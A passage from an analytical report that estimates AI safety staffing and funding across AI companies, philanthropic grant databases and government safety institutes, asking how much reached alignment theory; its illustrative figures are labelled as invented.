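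The choice also changes theory's share. The table below assumes 30 theorists, an invented number, and changes only the company staff in the total.

| Company staff included in the 2025 technical total | Total | Share of 30 theorists |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 85 | 604 | 5.0% |
| Olson's 370 in place of those 85 | 889 | 3.4% |
| McAleese's 85 and 500 post-training staff | 1,104 | 2.7% |
| McAleese's 85 and 1,000 post-training staff | 1,604 | 1.9% |

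An analyst who used the first row for an early year and the last row for a later one would find that theory's share had fallen by more than 60%, even if no theorist had left. The first row is the best measure of whether theory's share fell, because it compares theorists with other people doing safety research. Post-training staff would mostly be working on language models even if no one cared about safety, so they are poor evidence of where safety researchers went.

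### What the companies spend

Estimates of company spending inherit these problems, because they start from staff numbers. The most detailed public one dates from 2023 and covers OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a much smaller London startup. It asks what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits:

yearly cost = number of safety staff × average salary × 2.

The factor of 2 covers payroll taxes and benefits, which add about 30% to a salary, as well as offices, travel and computing. It came from the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly theoretical work, spent 1.6 times its wage bill in total, and Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models, spent 3.3 times. The resulting estimate was $32 million a year for the four companies together, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

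With the same staff and salaries, the theoretical institute's ratio would give about $26 million and Redwood's about $53 million, so the choice of ratio alone accounts for most of the published range. Redwood is the better comparison for an AI company because both run experiments on large models, which makes the upper half of the range more believable. The estimate's author thought it was probably too low because companies such as OpenAI spend far more on computing than nonprofits do.

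Computing could be a large part of safety spending. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If that computing power was worth $1 billion, an invented figure, the team's share would be worth $200 million, or $50 million a year. That alone would exceed the estimate for all four companies' safety spending. However, Leike's complaint that resources went to products suggests that the team got much less than it expected, so the promise is not evidence of what OpenAI spent.

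Salaries are a further source of error. At an assumed average of $200,000, the $32 million would pay for 80 people at the four companies. Fortune reported in 2024 that experienced AI researchers and engineers had received packages of up to $10 million. Three safety researchers with $10 million packages would have cost $30 million, nearly the entire estimate.

More recent figures allow only a very rough update. Applying the same formula and salary to Olson's 373 people gives about $149 million a year, nearly five times the 2023 estimate, but much of that rise comes from her broader definition. Another estimate uses Google DeepMind's reported spending of £1.3 billion in 2024, which Arb Research says leaves out most of the real total, including computing for its Gemini models. If safety staff were just under 3% of the workforce and cost as much per person as other staff, they would account for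 up to £39 million of that spending. The companies probably spent more on safety in 2025 than in 2022, whatever the definition, but none of these figures supports a growth rate.

### Theory inside the companies

Very little of this money and few of these people seem to go to theory. Judging by their names, none of OpenAI's eight subteams or Anthropic's thirteen teams does mainly mathematical work. These teams study how current models behave, how they work internally, and how to supervise them. Arb Research found that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda. It also found two teams at xAI, nominally focused on misuse, and a policy at Meta of building safety into capabilities research.

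Google DeepMind is the main exception. One of its safety groups works on causal incentives, using mathematical models of cause and effect to study what an agent has reason to do, which is close to agent foundations. Jonah Brown-Cohen, a Google DeepMind researcher, also wrote a 2025 paper with Geoffrey Irving on a new form of debate, which counts as theory in the broad sense. But Arb Research lists that paper under methods for using AI to align AI, and none of the fourteen works it lists under Google DeepMind itself is mainly mathematical, so a reader who looked only at the company's own entry would miss its theory work.

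Classifying people by their training would give yet another answer. Boaz Barak, whose personal views Arb Research cites in the absence of an official OpenAI agenda, became known for his work in theoretical computer science. He would count as a theorist by training, but not necessarily by his work at OpenAI.

The companies had few theorists to begin with, so it is much clearer that their growth lowers theory's share of the field than that it lowers the number of theorists. They could have hired people who would otherwise have done theory elsewhere. The departures that 苗 describes are not evidence of this, because the people who left worked on language models or policy and went to Anthropic and to nonprofits.

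## Grant databases of philanthropic funders

Philanthropic funders disclose more about their money than AI companies do about their staff, and several publish lists of grants that anyone can add up. Yet figures for what the largest of them, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gave to AI safety in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million. The two figures cover different kinds of work, and the analyst calculated the lower one before the year had ended.

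### From a list of grants to a yearly total

An entry in a grant database usually lists the grant's recipient, purpose, amount, award date and programme. To get a total for a year, an analyst decides which programmes count as AI safety and adds up all the grants those programmes awarded that year.

Grant databases count the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, $11 million over five years. The grant adds $11 million to the 2021 total and nothing to the next four years' totals, although it provided an average of about $2.2 million a year.

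A few large grants also dominate each total. By 2023 Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but the mean was $1.67 million. If one or two large grants move from December to January, spending can seem to fall when it has risen. Open Philanthropy's yearly AI totals rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021 on a straight-line fit. But they varied so much that seven totals with no underlying trend would produce a slope at least that steep, up or down, about 11% of the time.

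Programme labels can also lead to undercounting. Open Philanthropy paid for much of its AI safety training and outreach through a separate programme on global catastrophic risks, so a search for AI grants alone misses that funding. One analyst found 107 AI grants on the funder's website but only three labelled as AI in its downloadable file.

### The main funders and the FTX episode

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024) that Good Ventures provided over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Organisations it was willing to support often got 80% of their money from it.

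Since 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has mostly distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time recommenders assess the applications, and the donors fund the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which opened in 2017, made much smaller grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, many of them to individuals. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so some of the money it reports may also appear in those donors' records.

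The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By August it had awarded about $32 million for AI safety, including $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. The fund closed in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt, and many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money. The $32 million excludes those grants, but it could still be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier ones.

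The Future Fund's grants make 2022 an awkward baseline for measuring funding growth. They came to about half of what Open Philanthropy gave that year for technical work other than evaluations, and they stopped just as the boom began, so later growth looks slower if the 2022 total includes them. FTX's bankruptcy could also explain why some theorists lost funding in 2023, even if no funder preferred work on language models. Money was scarce that year for other reasons too. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's funds in 2022, but the two were becoming more independent of each other, and by September 2023 the LTFF expected a shortfall of about $450,000 a month.

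### What analysts found in the databases

The 2023 funding overview that estimated company safety spending at $32 million also added up the grant databases. As updated in January 2025, it put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, and the 2024 total from all sources at $111.2 million. About $20 million of that total came from the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI, which leaves roughly $91 million, nearly all of it philanthropic.

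Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much larger total for the same year. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024, which would make the AI safety total $450–750 million. That range is hard to reconcile with Todd's estimate, because if Good Ventures gave more than half of the total, it must have given more than $225 million. The funder's own broadest figure for 2024 is $168 million, although that seems to leave out policy grants.

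Neither estimate separates technical research from the rest. Tom Barnes, in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), tried to separate it that October. He downloaded Open Philanthropy's grants, kept those labelled as addressing potential risks from advanced AI, and excluded policy grants. He assigned each grant a research area, usually from its name alone, and acknowledged errors. He then grouped the areas into five clusters: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluating, field-building, and other.

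He found $28 million of technical grants for 2024 up to that point. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what a model can do, accounted for 68% of the money, mostly because of one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. About $9 million remained for everything else. His full-year projection matches a simple scaling-up of ten months to twelve:

0.32 × $28 million × 12/10 ≈ $10.8 million.

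The equivalent figures were $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023, so funding outside evaluations seemed to have fallen by 83% in two years. The $9 million also covered interpretability, robustness, field-building and several other areas, so theory received at most that much from the listed grants in the first ten months of 2024, and probably far less.

Barnes left evaluations out because he worried that they would show when dangerous systems had arrived without preventing anyone from building them. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed, arguing that a bad test result can persuade people to pay for safeguards. Funding still declines with evaluations included, since Barnes's projection for 2024 is then about $34 million, well below the 2022 figure without them.

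The most recent count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that itself raises and distributes grants. The bulletin's November edition puts Coefficient Giving's funding at $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

| Other funders in the bulletin | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
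| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |

With Coefficient Giving included, the entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

### Why the figures do not form one series

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports that its AI safety giving slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals of $168 million and $351 million for those years, across technical safety, security and field-building. Funding for technical safety alone rose 240%, from $46 million to $157 million. The best-known numbers for the funder are $46 million in 2023, $63.6 million in 2024, $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion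 in 2026. Read as a single series, they imply much faster growth, more than sixfold between 2024 and 2025.

Each row of the table below uses a different definition, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the figure counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, from the 2023 overview as updated | – | 46 | 63.6 | – | – |
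| Open Philanthropy's technical grants without evaluations, from Barnes | 62.1 | 43.4 | 10.8 (projected) | – | – |
| Coefficient Giving's technical grants, its own figures | – | – | 46 | 157 | – |
| Coefficient Giving's technical, security and field-building grants, its own figures | – | – | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 (expected) |
| Two Coefficient Giving funds in its public database, from Manifund | – | – | – | 409 | 287 (by autumn) |
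| SFF's grants for all causes, its own figures | – | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants | 32 | – | – | – | – |
| Every funder in the bulletin, added up | – | – | – | 566 | 1,852 (expected) |

The $409 million combines $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's fund for AI with $85 million from a second fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. Sources differ on what the $1 billion forecast covers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the funder's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the funder expected to move about that much of Good Ventures' money to AI causes. The September announcement links the figure to technical safety, security and field-building. The bulletin describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, which could include biosecurity. If it does, AI's share is nearer $850 million,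 because biosecurity had received more than $150 million by September.

Figures for SFF also vary with scope. The 2023 overview lists $13.2 million in SFF grants for AI safety in 2024, out of $19.86 million in total, but SFF's own chart shows $41 million for that year. Comparing the overview's 2024 figure with SFF's 2025 figure would suggest that SFF's giving nearly tripled, when by SFF's own count it fell by 15%.

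Public databases are also incomplete. Berger (2025), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the funder's list gave an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally left out grants that other donors made on Open Philanthropy's advice. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. New grants are also slow to appear. By autumn 2026, the list showed $287 million from the two funds for that year, although Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund found no entry for the $160 million grant to Resolution, which works on alignment theory, or for more than $70 million to Redwood Research.

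Old entries also change. The second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in September 2026, presumably because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. A yearly total therefore needs a retrieval date, which few published totals include.

Some support for AI safety never appears as an AI grant. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to avoid a financial stake in firms its policy grants might affect. An analyst could therefore find the money listed under malaria. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

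Multi-year grants also distort the recent totals. Redwood's grant covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, covers three. Together they add at least $138 million to the 2026 total, but spread evenly over their terms they provide about $58 million a year. This distortion is growing, because most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The 2026 total overstates what researchers can spend that year, and later totals may fall while the same researchers are still spending the money.

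A recommended grant may not be paid. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation it had made a few days earlier for a grant to John Wentworth, whose essay on Alice and Bob appears above, because it objected to public statements he had made. SFF had already paid him a smaller grant. His name is no longer on the 2026 list, so the list doesn't show that SFF had recommended funding him that year.

Regranting and pooled funds cause the same dollar to be recorded in more than one place. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025), the forum's fund of more than $10 million came from four AI companies and from philanthropists including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, both of whom also make grants directly. Recipients' announcements are another source of double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments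 to one research nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, all of which have their own rows in the bulletin.

Manifund thinks such overlaps don't substantially change its overall picture, and that seems right for the whole field. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, which could be nearly 30% of Manifund's own row but is only 0.3% of the total. The overlaps matter more in a count of theory grants, since a small group may get its first money from an intermediary. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how four people with budgets to give away made a joint $143,000 grant in 2023 that launched Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution.

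Trace, a database from Manifund, is the most ambitious attempt to collect these grants in one place. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reports that it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders since 2003. It is useful for finding grants but not yet for measuring growth, because Manifund used AI to assign most of the cause labels and guessed totals for funders that don't report. For example, Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. It also lists $25 million for the fund in 2026, whereas Manifund expects $40 million in its own bulletin.

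### Was the 2024 low real?

Barnes took his $28 million figure from the database with two months of the year left. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that some approved grants were not yet on the website, and called the figure a modest underestimate that wasn't directly comparable with earlier years. The funder's later figures allow a check on the size of the underestimate. Berger put technical commitments for 2024 at roughly $50 million, with about $25 million for benchmarks. A year later, the funder gave the total as $46 million.

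| Source for 2024 | Technical total | Evaluations and benchmarks | Everything else | Fall from $62.1 million in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, scaled to a full year | $34 million | $23 million | $11 million | 83% |
| Berger | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | 60% |
| Coefficient Giving's later total, with Berger's benchmark figure | $46 million | $25 million | $21 million | 66% |

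Barnes's projection for evaluations was nearly right. Almost all the money missing from his figures was for other work, where the later figures are roughly twice his. So late publication and the last two months of the year account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the fall he found. The remaining $37–41 million or so looks like a real cut in new commitments.

Differences in definition could shrink the drop further. Barnes's figure for 2022 includes some field-building, while Berger's covers technical research projects and may not. But the total for 2024 *with* benchmarks, $46–50 million, is 19–26% below the total for 2022 *without* them. So unless Barnes's labels contain large errors, new technical commitments fell. The money researchers had to spend probably fell by less, because groups with multi-year grants from 2021 and 2022 were still receiving payments.

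People at the funder give reasons consistent with a real cut in spending. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical team there, said a shortage of staff to assess technical grants had held back spending for a year or two. He added that when colleagues looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Berger later judged the funder had spent too slowly, which he blamed on difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the funder had been slow to see how better models were making safety research more productive.

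In 2024, funding fell for everything other than evaluations, including interpretability, which is mostly work on language models. Benchmarks for language models did gain funding, but their $25 million is well short of the $37–41 million that other work lost. These figures are not evidence that theory lost funding to language-model work.

The low was also brief, since technical grants more than tripled in 2025. Even if 60% of the $157 million went to evaluations, the remaining $63 million would match the 2022 peak, before adjusting for inflation.

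### Who paid for the growth

The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were all long-established in the field, and that AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Good Ventures, for example, was already funding AI safety in 2015. SFF's rise to $64 million in 2026 also came largely from established donors. Tallinn supplied $34.1 million of that year's main round, about as much as the fund's whole total for 2025, and the other $29 million came from Moskovitz, who already backed Coefficient Giving.

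Newer donors include the German investor Jan Beckers and the Astralis Foundation. Beckers co-founded a foundation for technology risk in 2023 and committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from the major AI companies. Their contributions are small compared with the $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving. Most of the new money therefore came from people who could have given it to theory at any time since the mid-2010s. This makes the case that theory and language-model work compete for money stronger than it would be if newcomers had supplied most of it.

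Much of the 2025 rise went to work on current models. Open Philanthropy mainly requested machine-learning research in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Berger had expected the call to distribute at least $40 million, and Coefficient Giving says it helped triple the technical funding total. The stated reason was that more capable models had made safety experiments more productive.

Staff who can assess grants may have been scarcer than money, as Muehlhauser argues. He estimates that each new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The writer Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organisations that could each put an extra $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may want other donors, may not meet the funder's bar for additional funding,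 or may be waiting for someone to look at it. If he is right, theorists compete with everyone else for grantmakers' attention. That favours large requests, and theory projects have often been small.

Forecasts for 2026 have been unreliable, with revisions both up and down. In March Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September it expected nearly to triple its 2025 figure. In July Manifund estimated Longview's 2026 giving by doubling the increase in Longview's running total since December. That total had risen from $89 million to $266 million, which implies about $350 million for the year. By November Manifund had switched to $200 million, a target from a recruitment page that Longview had since taken down. SFF's forecast rose from $20–40 million to $64 million.

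The entry for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is the least certain of the large ones. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers model safety, biological and cyber defence, and the effects of AI on young people. Across all its programmes, including medical research, it had announced $815 million in commitments by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. By November it had not published a list of recipients for the AI resilience grants, so outsiders cannot yet check the grants behind Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety. Without that estimate, the bulletin's total grows 2.8 times, from $566 million to $1.6 billion, instead of 3.3 times.

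### How much of it reached theory

Grant databases have no standard label for theory, but funders' stated preferences give some indication of how easily it gets funded. Todd wrote in December 2024 that most agent foundations work fell below Open Philanthropy's bar and that Good Ventures no longer funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He guessed that organisations in such categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He also estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other organisations did in the SFF round for which he had been a recommender. A theorist could therefore be worse off in a year when total funding doubled, if the increase came from a funder that would not consider her.

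The LTFF's decline made this worse for individuals. It had given $5–6 million a year through 2024, but its database shows only $1.2 million for 2025. Late entries could raise that figure, since the 2026 total more than doubled in two weeks when staff added seven old grants. Still, the fund was clearly shrinking, and in August 2026 it closed and was succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund. Agent foundations' share of philanthropic money seems to have fallen in 2025, and perhaps the amount did too, though nobody has added up the grants to confirm it.

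The answer for 2026 is different under the broad definition of theory. Besides Resolution's grant, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The two grants total $170 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to all technical safety research in 2025, although the larger one runs over several years and is partly conditional.

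Agent foundations has no grant on that scale. By the end of September, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, had awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants and another $75,000 in prizes. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give out about $45 million in its first round, may help the field more. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had not published a list of grants by 1 November.

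## Budgets and staff of government safety institutes

No government had an AI safety institute before 2023. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister said the UK's AI Security Institute was the world's first state-backed organisation of its kind. Any safety research these institutes fund is therefore paid for with new public money. It seems unlikely that a theorist lost a grant because the British government started testing AI models. The institutes can still hire people who would otherwise have done theory, although some of the UK institute's researchers have since left for Resolution.

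### The UK institute's money and staff

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on security, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. The institute now puts its funding at £66 million per financial year.

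The £100 million was a starting sum, not a yearly budget, so comparing it with the £66 million does not show a cut of a third. If the institute had spent the £100 million evenly over two years (a hypothetical schedule), it would have had £50 million a year, and £66 million would be a rise of 32%.

In October 2025, the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total, to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). This would have been a 9% cut from the 2025/26 budget before inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a 16% cut.

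A year later the government changed course and promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without saying over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute receives the money evenly over the four years of the earlier plan, its budget will average £90 million a year. If the money is spread over three years from 2027/28, the budget will be £100 million in each of them. Either would be a large increase on £66 million, but adding the whole £120 million to a single year would give £180 million.

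All these figures are plans. DSIT warned that its allocations were a guide and might not match its final spending. The table of main spending areas in its 2025–26 accounts, which DSIT (2026) published in July, has no separate line for the institute, so it doesn't show whether the institute spent its £66 million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that DSIT sponsored, spent £152.3 million that year, 17% less than its authorised £183.9 million.

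The prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Future figures will therefore also have to come from a different source. If the Cabinet Office groups its spending differently, the institute's budget could appear to jump or fall without any change in its funding.

The institute and DSIT's accounts both report more than 100 technical staff, which is higher than outside counts. "More than 100" is a lower limit, so it can't show growth. The budget isn't much help in estimating technical staff either. Dividing £66 million by Forethought's figure of about $320,000 per FTE gives roughly 270 staff, at an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. That is far more than the technical staff the institute reports, but the budget presumably also pays for policy and operations staff, computing and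 grants.

The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Other researchers share these facilities, so a count of safety spending should include only the institute's own use of them, for which it gives no figure.

### Testing, security and alignment

Most of the achievements DSIT's accounts list for the institute involve testing. The institute tested more than 30 advanced models, secured access agreements with the main developers, and published a report on what leading models can do in areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology. Its testing software, Inspect, is free for other researchers to use.

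Alignment is one of seven research areas that the institute lists as examples of its work. Another is control, which is about overseeing AI systems safely even if they are somewhat misaligned. A third, autonomy, covers tests of whether models can copy themselves, do AI research or evade human control. The other four are cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, AI's influence on people, and society's resilience to AI.

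The institute does not say how much it spends on each area. The table below divides the £66 million equally among the seven areas. This split is invented and ignores policy work and administration, but it shows how much the estimate of safety spending depends on the definition of AI safety.

| What counts as safety research | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| The whole institute | 66 |
| Alignment, control and autonomy | 28 |
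| Alignment and control | 19 |
| Alignment only | 9 |

Arb Research's definition of the technical field leaves out misuse, so the second row is probably the closest match. The true figure for alignment alone could be well below £9 million if testing costs more than its share, as the emphasis on testing in the accounts suggests. It could be higher in years when the institute pays out large alignment grants.

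The British government looks like a more important funder if the row for the whole institute is used instead of the alignment row. At $1.30 to the pound, the whole institute costs about $86 million a year, more than half of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety in 2025. The alignment row comes to about $12 million, or 8% of that commitment.

The definition matters even more for the October 2026 Budget. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The safety and security items total £479 million, of which a quarter, £120 million, is for the institute. The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, £154 million for cyber defence and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Alignment researchers worry about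 a similar danger, but the unit's job is to catch such systems in use, not to work out how to build better ones.

### Institutes in other countries

The American institute's budget has been much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024. The Biden administration then requested nearly $50 million more for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent agency, including funding for the institute, but Congress passed a stopgap law for 2025 that mostly held spending at existing levels. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards standards and national security risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Little of this work is alignment research, and even less is alignment theory.

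Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. Part of the institute's research programme runs through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, so adding CIFAR's safety grants to the institute's budget would count some money twice.

The European Commission's AI Office has a larger staff but is mainly a regulator, responsible for enforcing the European Union's AI Act. In 2025 the Commission said the office employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists. AI safety was one of five units when the office opened in 2024. Counting all 125 as safety researchers would overstate the number of researchers more than counting everyone at the UK institute would.

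Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute has mostly produced guidance on how to evaluate AI systems and probe them for weaknesses. The agency does much unrelated work, so its budget is a poor measure of spending on safety.

The UK probably accounts for most of the research money at government AI safety institutes, and its government funding for theory is the easiest to trace.

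### The Alignment Project

The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It began on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to a UK government press release. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also lists £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services.

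The fund grew to £27 million in early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the new money at the AI Impact Summit. The £27 million is the fund's total, not its annual budget, and has to pay for more than one round of grants.

The £27 million includes both government and private money. Excluding OpenAI's contribution leaves £21.4 million, from backers that include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, as well as public bodies in Canada and Australia. If the total includes Amazon's computing credits, governments can have given at most £16.4 million. Some of the backers' contributions may also appear in the philanthropic totals for 2025 and 2026, and the UK institute's contribution may come out of its budget of £66 million a year,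 so adding the full £27 million to either figure would risk double counting.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and funded 60. At most 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with almost 60% of those shortlisted. The number of applications shows that many researchers are willing to work on alignment if funded, but not that all of them were good enough to fund or would work on it full-time.

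If the fund had spent all £27 million on these 60 projects, the average grant would have been £450,000. The real average must be lower, since the institute planned to open another round in the summer of 2026.

The announcement names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the projects' fields but doesn't say how many projects belong to each. It describes three projects, which show how hard the sorting would be:

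| Project | What the researchers plan to do | Is it theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design | Economists at Yale and MIT will model how rules, incentives and memory affect the behaviour of AI systems | Yes, in the broad sense |
| Precision optimisation | Stanford researchers will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution | Partly |
| Scientist AI | The nonprofit LawZero will develop a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Mostly not |

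None of the three projects is clearly agent foundations, although the first comes close because it uses mathematics to study how agents respond to incentives. The institute chose them to show the range of its portfolio, so they are not evidence that a third of the 60 projects are theory. Even if a third of the money did go to theory, that would be £9 million over the life of the fund, less than a tenth of the $160 million Resolution grant.

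The fund's research questions are better evidence that it welcomed theorists. In its learning theory agenda, UK AISI asks for a mathematical limit on how fast a model can lose its safety constraints during further training. It also asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware of leading AI companies, whereas existing proofs often concern Solomonoff inductors, idealised predictors that no computer can run. The question about agents is close to agent foundations, and few other large funders have openly asked for such work.

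However, the same agenda can involve experiments, such as tracking a model's internal statistics during training to see whether it changes suddenly. A project that the institute classifies as learning theory may therefore contain few proofs.

The institute has a separate Challenge Fund of £5 million, with grants of up to £200,000. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes the fund as covering open questions in AI security and safety, such as misuse. The fund was not set up for theorists, though they could perhaps have applied.

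### Safeguarded AI

The largest British public programme for AI safety theory is outside the safety institute. ARIA, which funds high-risk research, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only if there was a mathematical guarantee that the action was safe enough.

For such a guarantee, researchers first write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI will act, such as an electricity grid, and a precise specification of which outcomes are acceptable. The AI then has to supply a proof that its plan meets the specification in that model, or that the chance of failure is below a set limit, and a separate program checks the proof. People would have to trust the model and the specification, but would not have to understand or trust the AI that found the plan. If the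 model of the grid omits a way in which it can fail, the plan can be dangerous even if the proof is correct.

The programme paid for theoretical alignment work in the broad sense, as well as software and practical applications. Little of the theoretical work is agent foundations, since it tries to constrain what an AI does rather than explain what goals or agents are.

The £59 million covers several years. Spread evenly over four years (another hypothetical schedule), it would be just under £15 million a year, more than the £9 million that the equal split gives to alignment at the safety institute. Counting only safety institutes could therefore leave out most government funding for theory.

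ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) describes "pivoting elements" of the Safeguarded AI programme to strengthen the technical foundations and tools that future approaches will need. ARIA's chair wrote that the agency had made bold revisions to its AI work because the technology was moving so fast. The description of the pivot doesn't give the amount of money moved. It suggests that ARIA still wants to fund mathematical foundations, but the original £59 million is no longer a reliable estimate of what theorists will receive.

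ARIA's accounts also show that the money arrived late. The agency signed research agreements worth £295 million in 2024–25 but spent only £16.5 million on research and development that year, across all its programmes. Even if all £16.5 million had gone to Safeguarded AI, it would have been 28% of that programme's budget. Research spending rose to £128.5 million in 2025–26. A count based on announcements would date the start of large-scale public funding for theory to 2024, but most of the money can't have reached researchers until at least a year later. The Alignment Project also began in 2025, so government money did little to support theory in 2022–2024 and much more in 2025–2026.

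## Surveys of research agendas that estimate how many people work on each

A survey of research agendas sorts the field by subject instead of by organisation, so it can include theorists who work alone or in organisations that mostly do something else. An agenda is a line of research with a shared aim or method, such as debate. Several groups can work on the same agenda, and each may also work on others. Gavin Leech and colleagues at Arb Research have published such a survey, called a "Shallow Review", towards the end of each year since 2023, with a rough FTE figure for many of the agendas. These reviews are the nearest thing to a repeated measurement of theory by the same team.

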